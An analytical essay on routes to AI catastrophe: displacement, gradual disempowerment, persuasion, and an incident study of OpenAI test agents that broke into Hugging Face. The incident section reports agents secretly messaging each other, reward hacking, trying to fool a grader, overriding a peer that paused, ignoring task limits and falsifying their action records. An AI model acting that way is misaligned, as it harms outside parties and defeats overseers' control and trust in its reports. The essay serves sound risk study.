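The scenario begins with software that helps managers make better decisions. The software proves good enough to replace them, and similar tools then replace engineers and other workers. Companies that keep human staff are slower and more expensive, so most of them close. Automated companies in mining, construction, electricity, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until together they can make everything they need themselves. For a while people are better off, because goods are cheap and many who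 lost their jobs received generous payments. But the companies' activities become too fast and complicated for anyone to follow, and by the time people understand the danger, they can no longer stop it.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a more general reason to expect this kind of outcome. Natural selection can act on non-living things if they vary, pass traits to the next generation and differ in how successfully they spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers build many versions, base new models on old ones and make more copies of those that sell. If a company does better with a system that ignores side effects or works without supervision, more companies will adopt systems like it, so these traits could spread even if no developer wanted them.

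One difficulty with the analogy is that people can choose what to select for. Breeders, for example, turned wolves into dogs that suit people. Laws and customers can similarly make a dangerous AI system unprofitable. Hendrycks answers that competition between companies and between countries weakens this control, because whoever is most careful loses ground. This pressure is real, but its strength varies. Airlines, for instance, compete fiercely but are all still subject to safety rules.

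The argument for displacement as a route to catastrophe has five premises:

1. AI systems and robots become able to run an entire industrial economy, including mines, power stations and repairs.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to let them do so.
3. The economy's measures of success leave out some of what people need to survive.
4. The economy grows large enough to destroy those things.
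5. People cannot change the measures, limit the growth or switch the systems off.

Premise 3 is overoptimisation across a whole economy. Profit and market share are proxies for human benefit, and air quality can fall far before the damage appears in a company's accounts. A single powerful system might reach the same result through instrumental convergence, by taking resources that help it achieve its goal.

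Premise 4 would require enormous growth. Suppose data centres use 1,000 TWh in 2030 and their consumption then doubles every five years. Their waste heat alone would take about 60 years to reach one watt per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly half the present warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. By then, data centres would use about 25 times as much energy as the whole world uses now. An automated economy might grow faster than that, and it could poison water or take over farmland much sooner, but today's electricity figures are not evidence that such an economy is coming.

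Premise 5 separates displacement from ordinary pollution. If voters and governments can still close a factory, an AI-run company that drains a region's water is a familiar problem, and the remedy is an enforced law. The companies' owners need air and water too. Each might hope that somebody else will pay to protect the environment, as countries do with climate change, but people overcame that problem with the Montreal Protocol while they were still in charge. The damage has no limit only when people have lost the ability to stop it. Displacement therefore depends on loss of control, and it kills people through damage to the environment.

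Chin's classification supports this reading because it puts an AI-dominated economy under gradual loss of control rather than environmental risk. In that scenario, people lose their jobs to machines and can no longer afford what they need to survive, while there is still enough food and water for everyone.

Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply, so they already compete with other users for limited electricity. For now, people still have a say in whether they are built, because the companies must apply for grid connections and permits. Residents in many places are opposing the projects. An automated economy could displace people only if they could no longer stop its projects by refusing permits.

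## Societal disruption: concentrated power, damaged public knowledge and gradual loss of influence

Residents can block a data centre because officials depend on their votes and taxes. AI could weaken that dependence. This would be a structural risk, because it could happen even if every system worked as intended and nobody broke the law.

### Harm without a fault or a culprit

A small example comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people compete for short-term work. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied what happened after the site gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters matched the job posts more closely, so employers could no longer rely as much on a close match as a sign of a good applicant. The correlation between how well a letter matched the post and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 52%. Employers started relying on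 work histories instead, so a capable newcomer with no history has probably lost a way to stand out.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a larger version of the problem, in which companies replace workers who are also customers. Suppose ten firms can each save 10 million dollars by automating. Each time one does, its former workers spend less, which costs each of the ten firms 2 million. A firm that automates alone gains 8 million. If all ten automate, each saves 10 million but loses 20 million, so every firm is 10 million worse off and the workers lose their wages. An agreement not to automate would collapse, because any firm could gain 8 million by breaking it.

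This example meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural causes, because replacing one manager with a kinder one would barely change the outcome. It assumes that most of the lost wages are never replaced. The trap would be much weaker if the workers soon found similar jobs or the government made up their income.

Writers on "systemic risk" include far more than this. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) screened 1,452 academic documents, kept 86, and drew from them 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. The categories include discrimination, damage to democracy, irreversible changes in human relationships, and harm to animals or to AI systems that can suffer. Four of the 13 (control, environment, security and warfare) belong mostly to the other routes to catastrophe. The reviewers recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible,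 so the length of the list doesn't show how great the danger is.

### When many small harms become one catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through smaller disruptions that build up and weaken society until it collapses after a triggering event it could have survived earlier. Kasirzadeh contrasts this accumulative view with the decisive view, in which an extremely capable AI system suddenly causes extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The philosopher Toby Ord expressed the decisive view in 2020 when he wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

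Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

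The story could equally illustrate weaponisation, because its trigger is a cyberattack. The attack was decisive if the blackout would have destroyed civilisation even without the earlier damage. If a healthier society would have restored power within weeks, the accumulated harms made the difference.

Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical threshold lies. Adding up the harm is a poor way to find it, because many small harms become a single catastrophe when each makes it harder to recover from the others. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, but one crash does not make the world less able to cope with the next.

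Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1% chance of never recovering from a vast blackout, and AI then damages it in five ways. If each kind of damage adds 0.2 percentage points, the chance rises to 1.1%. If each triples the chance, it rises to about 24%. The first kind of damage raises it to 0.3% in both cases, so someone who measured the chance at that point could not tell whether the effects would add or multiply.

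Nobody knows whether the real harms would add up or multiply. Kasirzadeh suggests investigating this with computer simulations and a network of monitoring bodies, and argues that the world is so closely connected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. But the world recovered from the pandemic, partly because the same connections let scientists share data and companies ship vaccines, so it is weaker evidence for permanent collapse than for spread.

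### Rulers who no longer need people

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators currently rely on other people, who may refuse orders. AI could remove this limit in steps:

1. A ruler gives AI systems the work of soldiers, police and officials.
2. Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages, so the government needs its citizens' work less.
3. Strikes, protests and refusals to obey lose their force.
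4. The ruler can cancel elections or take away rights at little cost.
5. Automated surveillance and weapons prevent anyone from reversing this.

The best historical evidence concerns step 2. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and wealthy families loyal. Countries that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had more reason to build schools and extend political rights.

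But Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Income that does not depend on citizens makes democracy easier to dismantle, but does not make its loss inevitable. Oil states still need human soldiers, so we can learn little from them about steps 3 to 5.

Solving the technical problem of alignment would not prevent this kind of takeover and could even help it, because a dictator would need an army of machines that reliably does what its owner wants.

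Companies could gain similar power. Grey and Segerie note that a few cloud providers control much of the infrastructure for AI, and that taking part in society might eventually require access to systems that a handful of companies own. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes two ways corporate control of AI could threaten a government. The government might come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, which would give the company political power even if it had not sought it. Or a small group inside the company might use its most advanced systems to stage a coup that would once have needed many conspirators. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that an engineer or hacker could plant a hidden means of control in a powerful system and use it to seize power suddenly.

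Grey and Segerie expect this concentration of power to be nearly impossible to reverse once established. That is too confident for now, because several companies compete and some release models that anyone can download. Governments can also break up a company or take it over. However, a takeover would only move the power to the state, and a coup by officials would then be the greater worry.

### Persuasion and shared knowledge

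AI could damage public knowledge by persuading people of false claims. It could also give such good advice that people stop learning for themselves.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

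The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to 1,000 pounds for everyone except the random members of the public. The debaters helped choose the topics and had three weeks' notice.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
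| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They still trailed it by 4.1 points.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote messages of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

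False claims could also persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information. This is worrying for public knowledge because a system that makes up claims can produce them as fast as one that reports facts.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a 1-pound bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

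Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. One conversation therefore changes little in the long run, but people may talk to a chatbot every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

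Persuasion could help cause a catastrophe if one group controlled the best systems, reached most of the population repeatedly, and faced no effective reply. In practice, rival parties can use AI too, and many people would not spend 14 minutes debating policy with a stranger without being paid. Equal access would still leave some danger because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies supplying the models could decide which positions the models will argue for.

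Kasirzadeh's scenario also relies on propaganda tailored to each person, but the evidence that tailoring makes messages more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues, which found that messages matched to people's personalities were significantly more persuasive, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found only small effects.

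If fake recordings and messages became common enough, people might stop trusting real ones, such as an evacuation warning or a report of election fraud, even if the fakes persuaded nobody. Kasirzadeh worries that messages imitating friends and relatives would extend this distrust to private life. The persuasion experiments do not test for this loss of trust, because each participant dealt with one partner and one topic and did not have to sort true reports from thousands of false ones.

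Even accurate AI could damage public knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a model in which people create shared knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and adds a little to what medicine knows. If AI supplies the diagnosis, the patient still benefits, but the doctor learns less and passes less on. Over time, shared knowledge shrinks, and the AI's advice gets worse because it draws on that knowledge.

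In the model, this happens only if people sharply reduce their own effort once AI meets their immediate needs. The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge, which would be wrong if AI systems made and published discoveries. Doctors who used the time they saved to study harder cases could even add more to shared knowledge than before.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues combine economic, political and cultural changes into one argument. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need people to function. In the United States, consumers do about 70% of the spending in the economy, and workers receive about 60% of the income. If AI did most of the work, this dependence would disappear, and human influence could decline even if no AI system sought power.

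Competition between firms would drive the switch to AI, as in Critch's production web, and a country that insisted that humans make decisions might fall behind militarily. Schools and employers might also stop training people for jobs they expected AI to take over, which would make the switch harder to avoid.

Culture could change in the same way. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so one that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a harmless early example in "Sydney", a moody, sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing entered the data used to train later models, and models from other companies can now easily imitate it.

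Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on healthy institutions to correct the others often just moves the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income, nobody goes hungry, but citizens who once funded the state now depend on it for money and have less bargaining power if it ignores them. Meanwhile, the companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying for lower taxes and weaker rules.

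The outcome could be relative or absolute disempowerment. For example, an economy that produces 100 units of goods, all for people, might grow to 1,000 units, of which people receive 200 and AI systems use the rest for their own operations. People would be twice as rich but direct only a fifth of the economy, which is relative disempowerment. It would become absolute if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people could not afford to live.

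Current employment figures show at most the beginning of such a process. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites more than 100,000 layoffs in the technology industry in 2025, with AI given as a main reason in over half the cases. This is weak evidence, since a company may prefer to blame AI rather than admit it hired too many people.

Two studies from 2025 used better data and reached different results. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen examined American payroll records and found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. In "Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", Humlum and Vestergaard studied about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and found no significant effect of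 chatbots on pay or hours.

Both results could be right, because if employers hire fewer beginners, young people lose opportunities while those who already have jobs notice little. But both studies cover a period before today's more capable AI agents, and neither tests the full argument, which requires human work to become unnecessary across most of the economy. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the share of American income that goes to workers has stayed near 60% for more than a century. A large and lasting fall in that share would be much stronger evidence for the argument than one year of weak graduate hiring.

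### Whether people could stop or reverse it

Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to be global and permanent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that they and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out human resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. The European Union, China and the United States also already regulate AI differently, so people are unlikely to lose influence everywhere at once.

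The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, however, and the British government used soldiers against them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such resistance even easier to predict and suppress. People have a good chance of being heard if they object while employers still need workers and governments still need human police, but once AI has taken over those jobs, they may have no labor left to withhold.

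If Jedlička's objection is right, people are less likely to quietly lose power to AI, but partly because violent conflict over AI is more likely. Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI, before anyone has built it.

Another reason for optimism is that people have reversed severe losses of freedom before. In October 1989, security forces in Leipzig let a huge crowd march against the East German government, which fell within months. But the march succeeded because the government depended on people who could decide not to shoot, and automation would remove that safeguard. Past recoveries are therefore good evidence that people could regain lost freedoms in the next few years, but much weaker evidence that they could do so under a state that no longer needs human soldiers.

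Institutions also adapt, as employers on Freelancer.com did when they began relying on work histories instead of cover letters. But they did so to protect their own interests, not those of newcomers. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments to adjust to AI, but fear they will do so in ways that leave people out, because serving people will no longer help them compete. Laws can change those incentives, as long as voters still have enough power to get them passed.

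Some of these outcomes are catastrophes only in a loose sense. Higher unemployment among graduates is a serious problem, but it is not comparable to a million deaths, and calling every social harm a catastrophe would make the term useless for setting priorities. Relative disempowerment might even leave people healthier and richer than they are today. Supporters of the disempowerment argument reply that a population that could never again choose its own future would have suffered an existential loss, however comfortable it was.

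Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence. This definition excludes a monopoly that a court can break up and a dictatorship whose soldiers might still change sides.

The test is hard to apply in time. Kulveit and colleagues list finding the point of no return as a task for future research, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority. But we can watch for earlier warning signs, such as people losing the ability to switch off an important system, win a court case against its owner, or vote out the government that relies on it.

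## Cases that fit more than one category

In July 2026, OpenAI could still have switched off the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but for more than a week it did not know what they were doing. We could call the episode overoptimisation, a cyber attack, an organisational failure or a loss of control, and each label suggests a different remedy.

### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without unrestricted access to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The roughly 700 attackers came from this group.

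Impossible tasks seem to have started much of the trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. An agent can score well on an impossible task only by cheating, and OpenAI had let many of the agents keep trying for days.

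Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. They had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the automatic grader would also check how they had found the answer. Instead of simply submitting it, they looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check and would have passed the answers anyway.

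METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they expected the results to be useful and partly because they generally tended to help other agents. Some agents refused to join. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' attempts to look up solutions, but also says that many continued the attack days after they had found the right answer.

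METR's conclusion has limits. Its three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. They inferred motives from what the agents wrote while working, which may not fully explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it noted every removal that was important to its conclusions.

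### Which label fits the intrusion

Overoptimisation explains where the behaviour came from better than it explains the attack itself. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in training that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. This was reward hacking, and the score reinforced it. Similar behaviour became more common as training went on. The July attack, however, did not raise any score. The agents were probably repeating a habit that training had rewarded, like the models in Gui's experiment that searched for leaked answers where there were none.

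Hugging Face treated the episode as a cyber attack. It shut the attackers out and announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face could do this without knowing whether the attacker was a criminal or a runaway test. But the episode is hard to classify, because lists of AI risks usually put cyber attacks under malicious use, and nobody at OpenAI had wanted to attack Hugging Face.

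There is also good evidence of organisational failure. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message system and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood how much the agents were communicating.

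OpenAI had also run the test without many of the protections it uses in its products. It found that its usual instructions and software set-up could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the test. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI reached both conclusions after the event, when it knew what to look for. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and planned remedies, so the evidence about organisational failure comes mostly from OpenAI.

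The intrusion does not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. It had missed one version, which it found and shut down on 29 July.

Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained a false entry. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people rather than the automatic grader. This is somewhat reassuring, since a system trying to escape human control would have more reason to deceive people. But people may rely on the same records, so a technique for fooling the grader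 could also mislead them.

The best description therefore uses several of the labels. Overoptimisation during training probably helped cause the behaviour, a cyber attack was the means, and poor oversight allowed it to continue. OpenAI lost control of the agents for a time, but not in the lasting sense that makes loss of control a route to catastrophe.

### A pathogen made with AI's help

If a person uses an AI model to help make a dangerous virus, the case could fit two of the Delphi study's categories, "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues place a harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally result from misuse, misalignment or an accident.

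This rule puts the Hugging Face intrusion under dangerous capabilities, because no human directed the agents to attack. The virus case fits both categories, as Saeri and colleagues accept. The attack requires a person, which suggests the weapons category, but the model's knowledge of biology could also cause an outbreak if a misaligned agent used it or if a well-meaning laboratory followed a dangerous suggestion.

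The rule cannot fully separate the two, because a single attack can involve both a weapon, which is a means, and a capability, which is a hazard.

The overlap also affects probabilities. An expert might think there is a 6% chance that a person will deliberately cause a catastrophe with an AI-designed virus, a 2% chance that a misaligned system will cause one, and a 1% chance that one will happen by accident. If only one of these can happen, the total is 9%. The weapons category covers the 6%, but dangerous capabilities covers all 9%, since its definition includes malicious people. Adding the two categories would count the 6% twice and give 15%.

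Considering both, however, helps a government choose precautions. Checks on people who order synthetic DNA could stop a malicious buyer but would do little to prevent a mistake by a trusted laboratory. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model could reduce all three risks but would also make the model less useful to medical researchers.

### A crash with no single culprit

The 2010 flash crash, which briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares, is hard to classify for a different reason. Chin reports that US regulators traced it to one very large order to sell futures contracts (agreements to trade later at a set price) and to high-speed trading programs that added to the selling. Each sale pushed prices down and gave other programs a reason to sell.

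In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he never meant to complete, and said this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the following year. But one trader could not have caused such a fall without so many programs ready to react to one another. Another large order on another day might have had a similar effect, so the crash fits Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural category better than misuse.

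An automatic five-second pause in the futures market helped stop the fall, and regulators later introduced trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too quickly. Neither measure required finding a culprit. Punishing Sarao may have discouraged other manipulators, but it could not stop honest traders' programs from triggering each other.

Chin treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control because traders had handed decisions to machines over many years, even though the crash took minutes. The loss was about ten times the Delphi study's financial threshold for a catastrophe, but the market soon recovered most of it, and people never lost the power to change how the market worked. The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can interact in unplanned ways, but not that people would be unable to regain control afterwards.

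The Hugging Face agents also influenced one another. OpenAI reports that one agent noted that it should not harm real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Unlike the trading programs, these agents all belonged to one company, so it was clear who was responsible for stopping them.

### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin's alternative to putting each risk in one category is to describe it along seven dimensions:

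- Intent: whether someone means to cause the harm.
- Competency: whether the AI succeeds at something people do not want, or fails at something they do want.
- Entity: whether the risk comes from humans, AI or a combination.
- Polarity: whether one agent causes the harm or several cause it by interacting.
- Linearity: whether the harm follows a direct chain of events, or arises through feedback and cascading failures.
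- Reach: whether the harm falls mainly on those involved in the activity (internalised) or spreads to outsiders (externalised).
- Order: whether the harm is a direct effect (first-order) or results from an earlier effect (second-order), as when mass unemployment leads to political unrest.

Chin rates six risks this way. "Variable" means the answer depends on the case or the dimension matters little for that risk.

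| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Cyber attack | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single-agent | Linear | Internalised | First |
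| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi-agent | Non-linear | Internalised | First |
| Environmental risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalised | First |
| Geopolitical risk | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalised | Second |

None of the six rows fits the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents were competent and the harm was a direct effect of their actions, as in the row for cyber attacks. But many agents interacted, and each discovery they shared drew in more of them, which resembles gradual loss of control. The harm also reached a company that had no part in the test. Intent is the hardest to rate, because OpenAI did not mean to attack anyone but the agents broke in on purpose, and Chin's scheme does not specify whose intent should count.

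This approach lets us choose remedies without first agreeing on a label. For risks involving many agents, Chin suggests mapping how the agents interact and planning for threats that arise between them. A tester who examined each Hugging Face agent separately could have missed how they encouraged one another. For unintentional harm, Chin recommends investigating why failures happen and making people more accountable for them. Both would be useful at OpenAI, whether we call the incident a cyber attack or a loss of control.

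The ratings are one author's judgement, and some are questionable. For example, Chin rates biological attacks as internalised, although most people who died in an epidemic would have had nothing to do with making or releasing the pathogen. In the text, Chin calls the competency and order of gradual loss of control "variable", but the summary reproduced above gives them definite ratings. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and does not estimate how likely or severe any of the risks is. People can therefore use the scheme to look for missing precautions, but not to decide which risk to deal with first.

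### Race pressure and organisational failure

A race to develop AI is a risk factor, but the Delphi study also rates it as a separate risk, called "competitive dynamics". The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments continued their existing practices. That figure presumably reflects the accidents, attacks and other harms that a race might lead to, many of which the study also lists separately.

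Race pressure can raise the risk from all four main routes. A company in a hurry may leave flawed tasks in its training, which encourages overoptimisation. It may release a model without good safeguards against people who want to build weapons. It may power its data centres with whatever fuel it can get soonest. Its customers, afraid of falling behind, may hand decisions to AI before anyone understands the effects on society.

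Suppose each of the four routes independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given period. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 3.9%. If an AI race doubles the risk from every route, the total rises to about 7.8%. Eliminating one route while the race continued would reduce the total to 5.9%, but ending the race would bring it back to 3.9%. Under these assumptions, ending the race reduces the risk more than eliminating any one route.

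Organisational failure also affects several routes. A company that ignores alarms about its own agents may miss a thief stealing its models or a customer using them to plan an attack. Since the incident, OpenAI has expected staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They can do this before anyone knows the cause.

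A company can fix its own alarm procedures, but it can't end a race by itself. OpenAI says its response to the incident caused significant costs and delays to its research. A company that expects its rivals to keep going has a reason to avoid such delays, and so to treat a warning as less serious than it is. Competitive pressure plausibly explains some safety failures, but we should not assume it explains all of them. OpenAI may have restarted its tests on 7 July because of that pressure, or only because it mistakenly believed it had fixed the problem.

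### A wrong label and a wrong remedy

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to look for answers that would let them pass the test. If that were the whole explanation, the natural remedy would be for developers to remove the answers from websites and keep them on a computer that no agent could reach.

METR's later findings suggest that this would have missed the main problem. The agents had a way to produce every answer within about four hours, according to Greenblatt, and attacked Hugging Face more than two days later. Even if the website had held no answers, they would have had a reason to search it for information about the grader.

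A remedy based on METR's account would start with the impossible tasks and the training that taught agents to look for ways around them. Developers could remove any broken tasks they find, and reward agents for stopping or for reporting that a task seems impossible. OpenAI says it is expanding this kind of training. Until that training takes effect, developers could also tell agents clearly what they may do when they get stuck.

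METR has called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents or at least review the findings. According to The Decoder, it wants them to ask which motives drove the behaviour and how training and working conditions produced them. A company under attack has to act before such an investigation is finished. Cutting the agents off from the internet was the right emergency measure, whether they were looking for answers or for information about the grader. It was not enough in the long term, because OpenAI had already tried to keep agents off the internet, and they had found ways around its controls in both May and July.

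## How experts rank the routes, and how far the rankings can be trusted

Governments and companies cannot guard equally against every AI risk, so they need some idea of which ones matter most. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so researchers have no past cases to count and ask experts instead. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 worried most about false information, but two years later, specialists in AI risk gave especially high chances of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and weapons. The two groups may disagree less than it seems, because they answered different questions.

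### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for their Delphi study. To qualify, a person needed at least two years of relevant work experience or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and about four in five experts completed all of them.

Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

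| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss (dollars) | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under 10,000 | Minor and reversible at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | 10,000 to 1 million | Moderate to significant, at least partly reversible |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | 1 million to 100 million | Major and long-term, up to whole ecosystems |
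| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | 100 million to 10 billion | Widespread ecosystem collapse or irreversible loss of habitat |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | 100 billion or more | Devastation of a continent, or global ecological collapse |

If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached.

The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organisations and governments continue their current practices and add no measures aimed specifically at AI. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept this second description short, so experts may have imagined different measures, from a few extra safety tests to a licensing system for AI companies.

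The table below gives the five risks with the highest mean severity, followed by misalignment and environmental harm. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
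| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | Outside the top five | 17% | 12% |

The order within the top five means very little. Three risks tie for first place, and the fifth is only 0.05 points behind them on a five-point scale. The confidence intervals also overlap, and they cover only the uncertainty from which experts happened to take part. They would not show whether specialists in AI risk, as a group, are too worried or not worried enough.

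Mean severity is also a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, it is an average of the five severity levels, weighted by their probabilities. A risk certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. False information can therefore rank above misalignment on mean severity even though experts thought misalignment more likely to cause a catastrophe. The average also treats each step on the scale as equal, although moving from level 3 to level 4 could mean 500,000 deaths instead of 50.

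The entries closest to the four main routes are weapons and cyberattacks (21%), power centralisation (18%), misalignment (about 17%) and environmental harm (17%). The experts hardly distinguished between the routes, so the study gives little support for concentrating on one and neglecting the rest.

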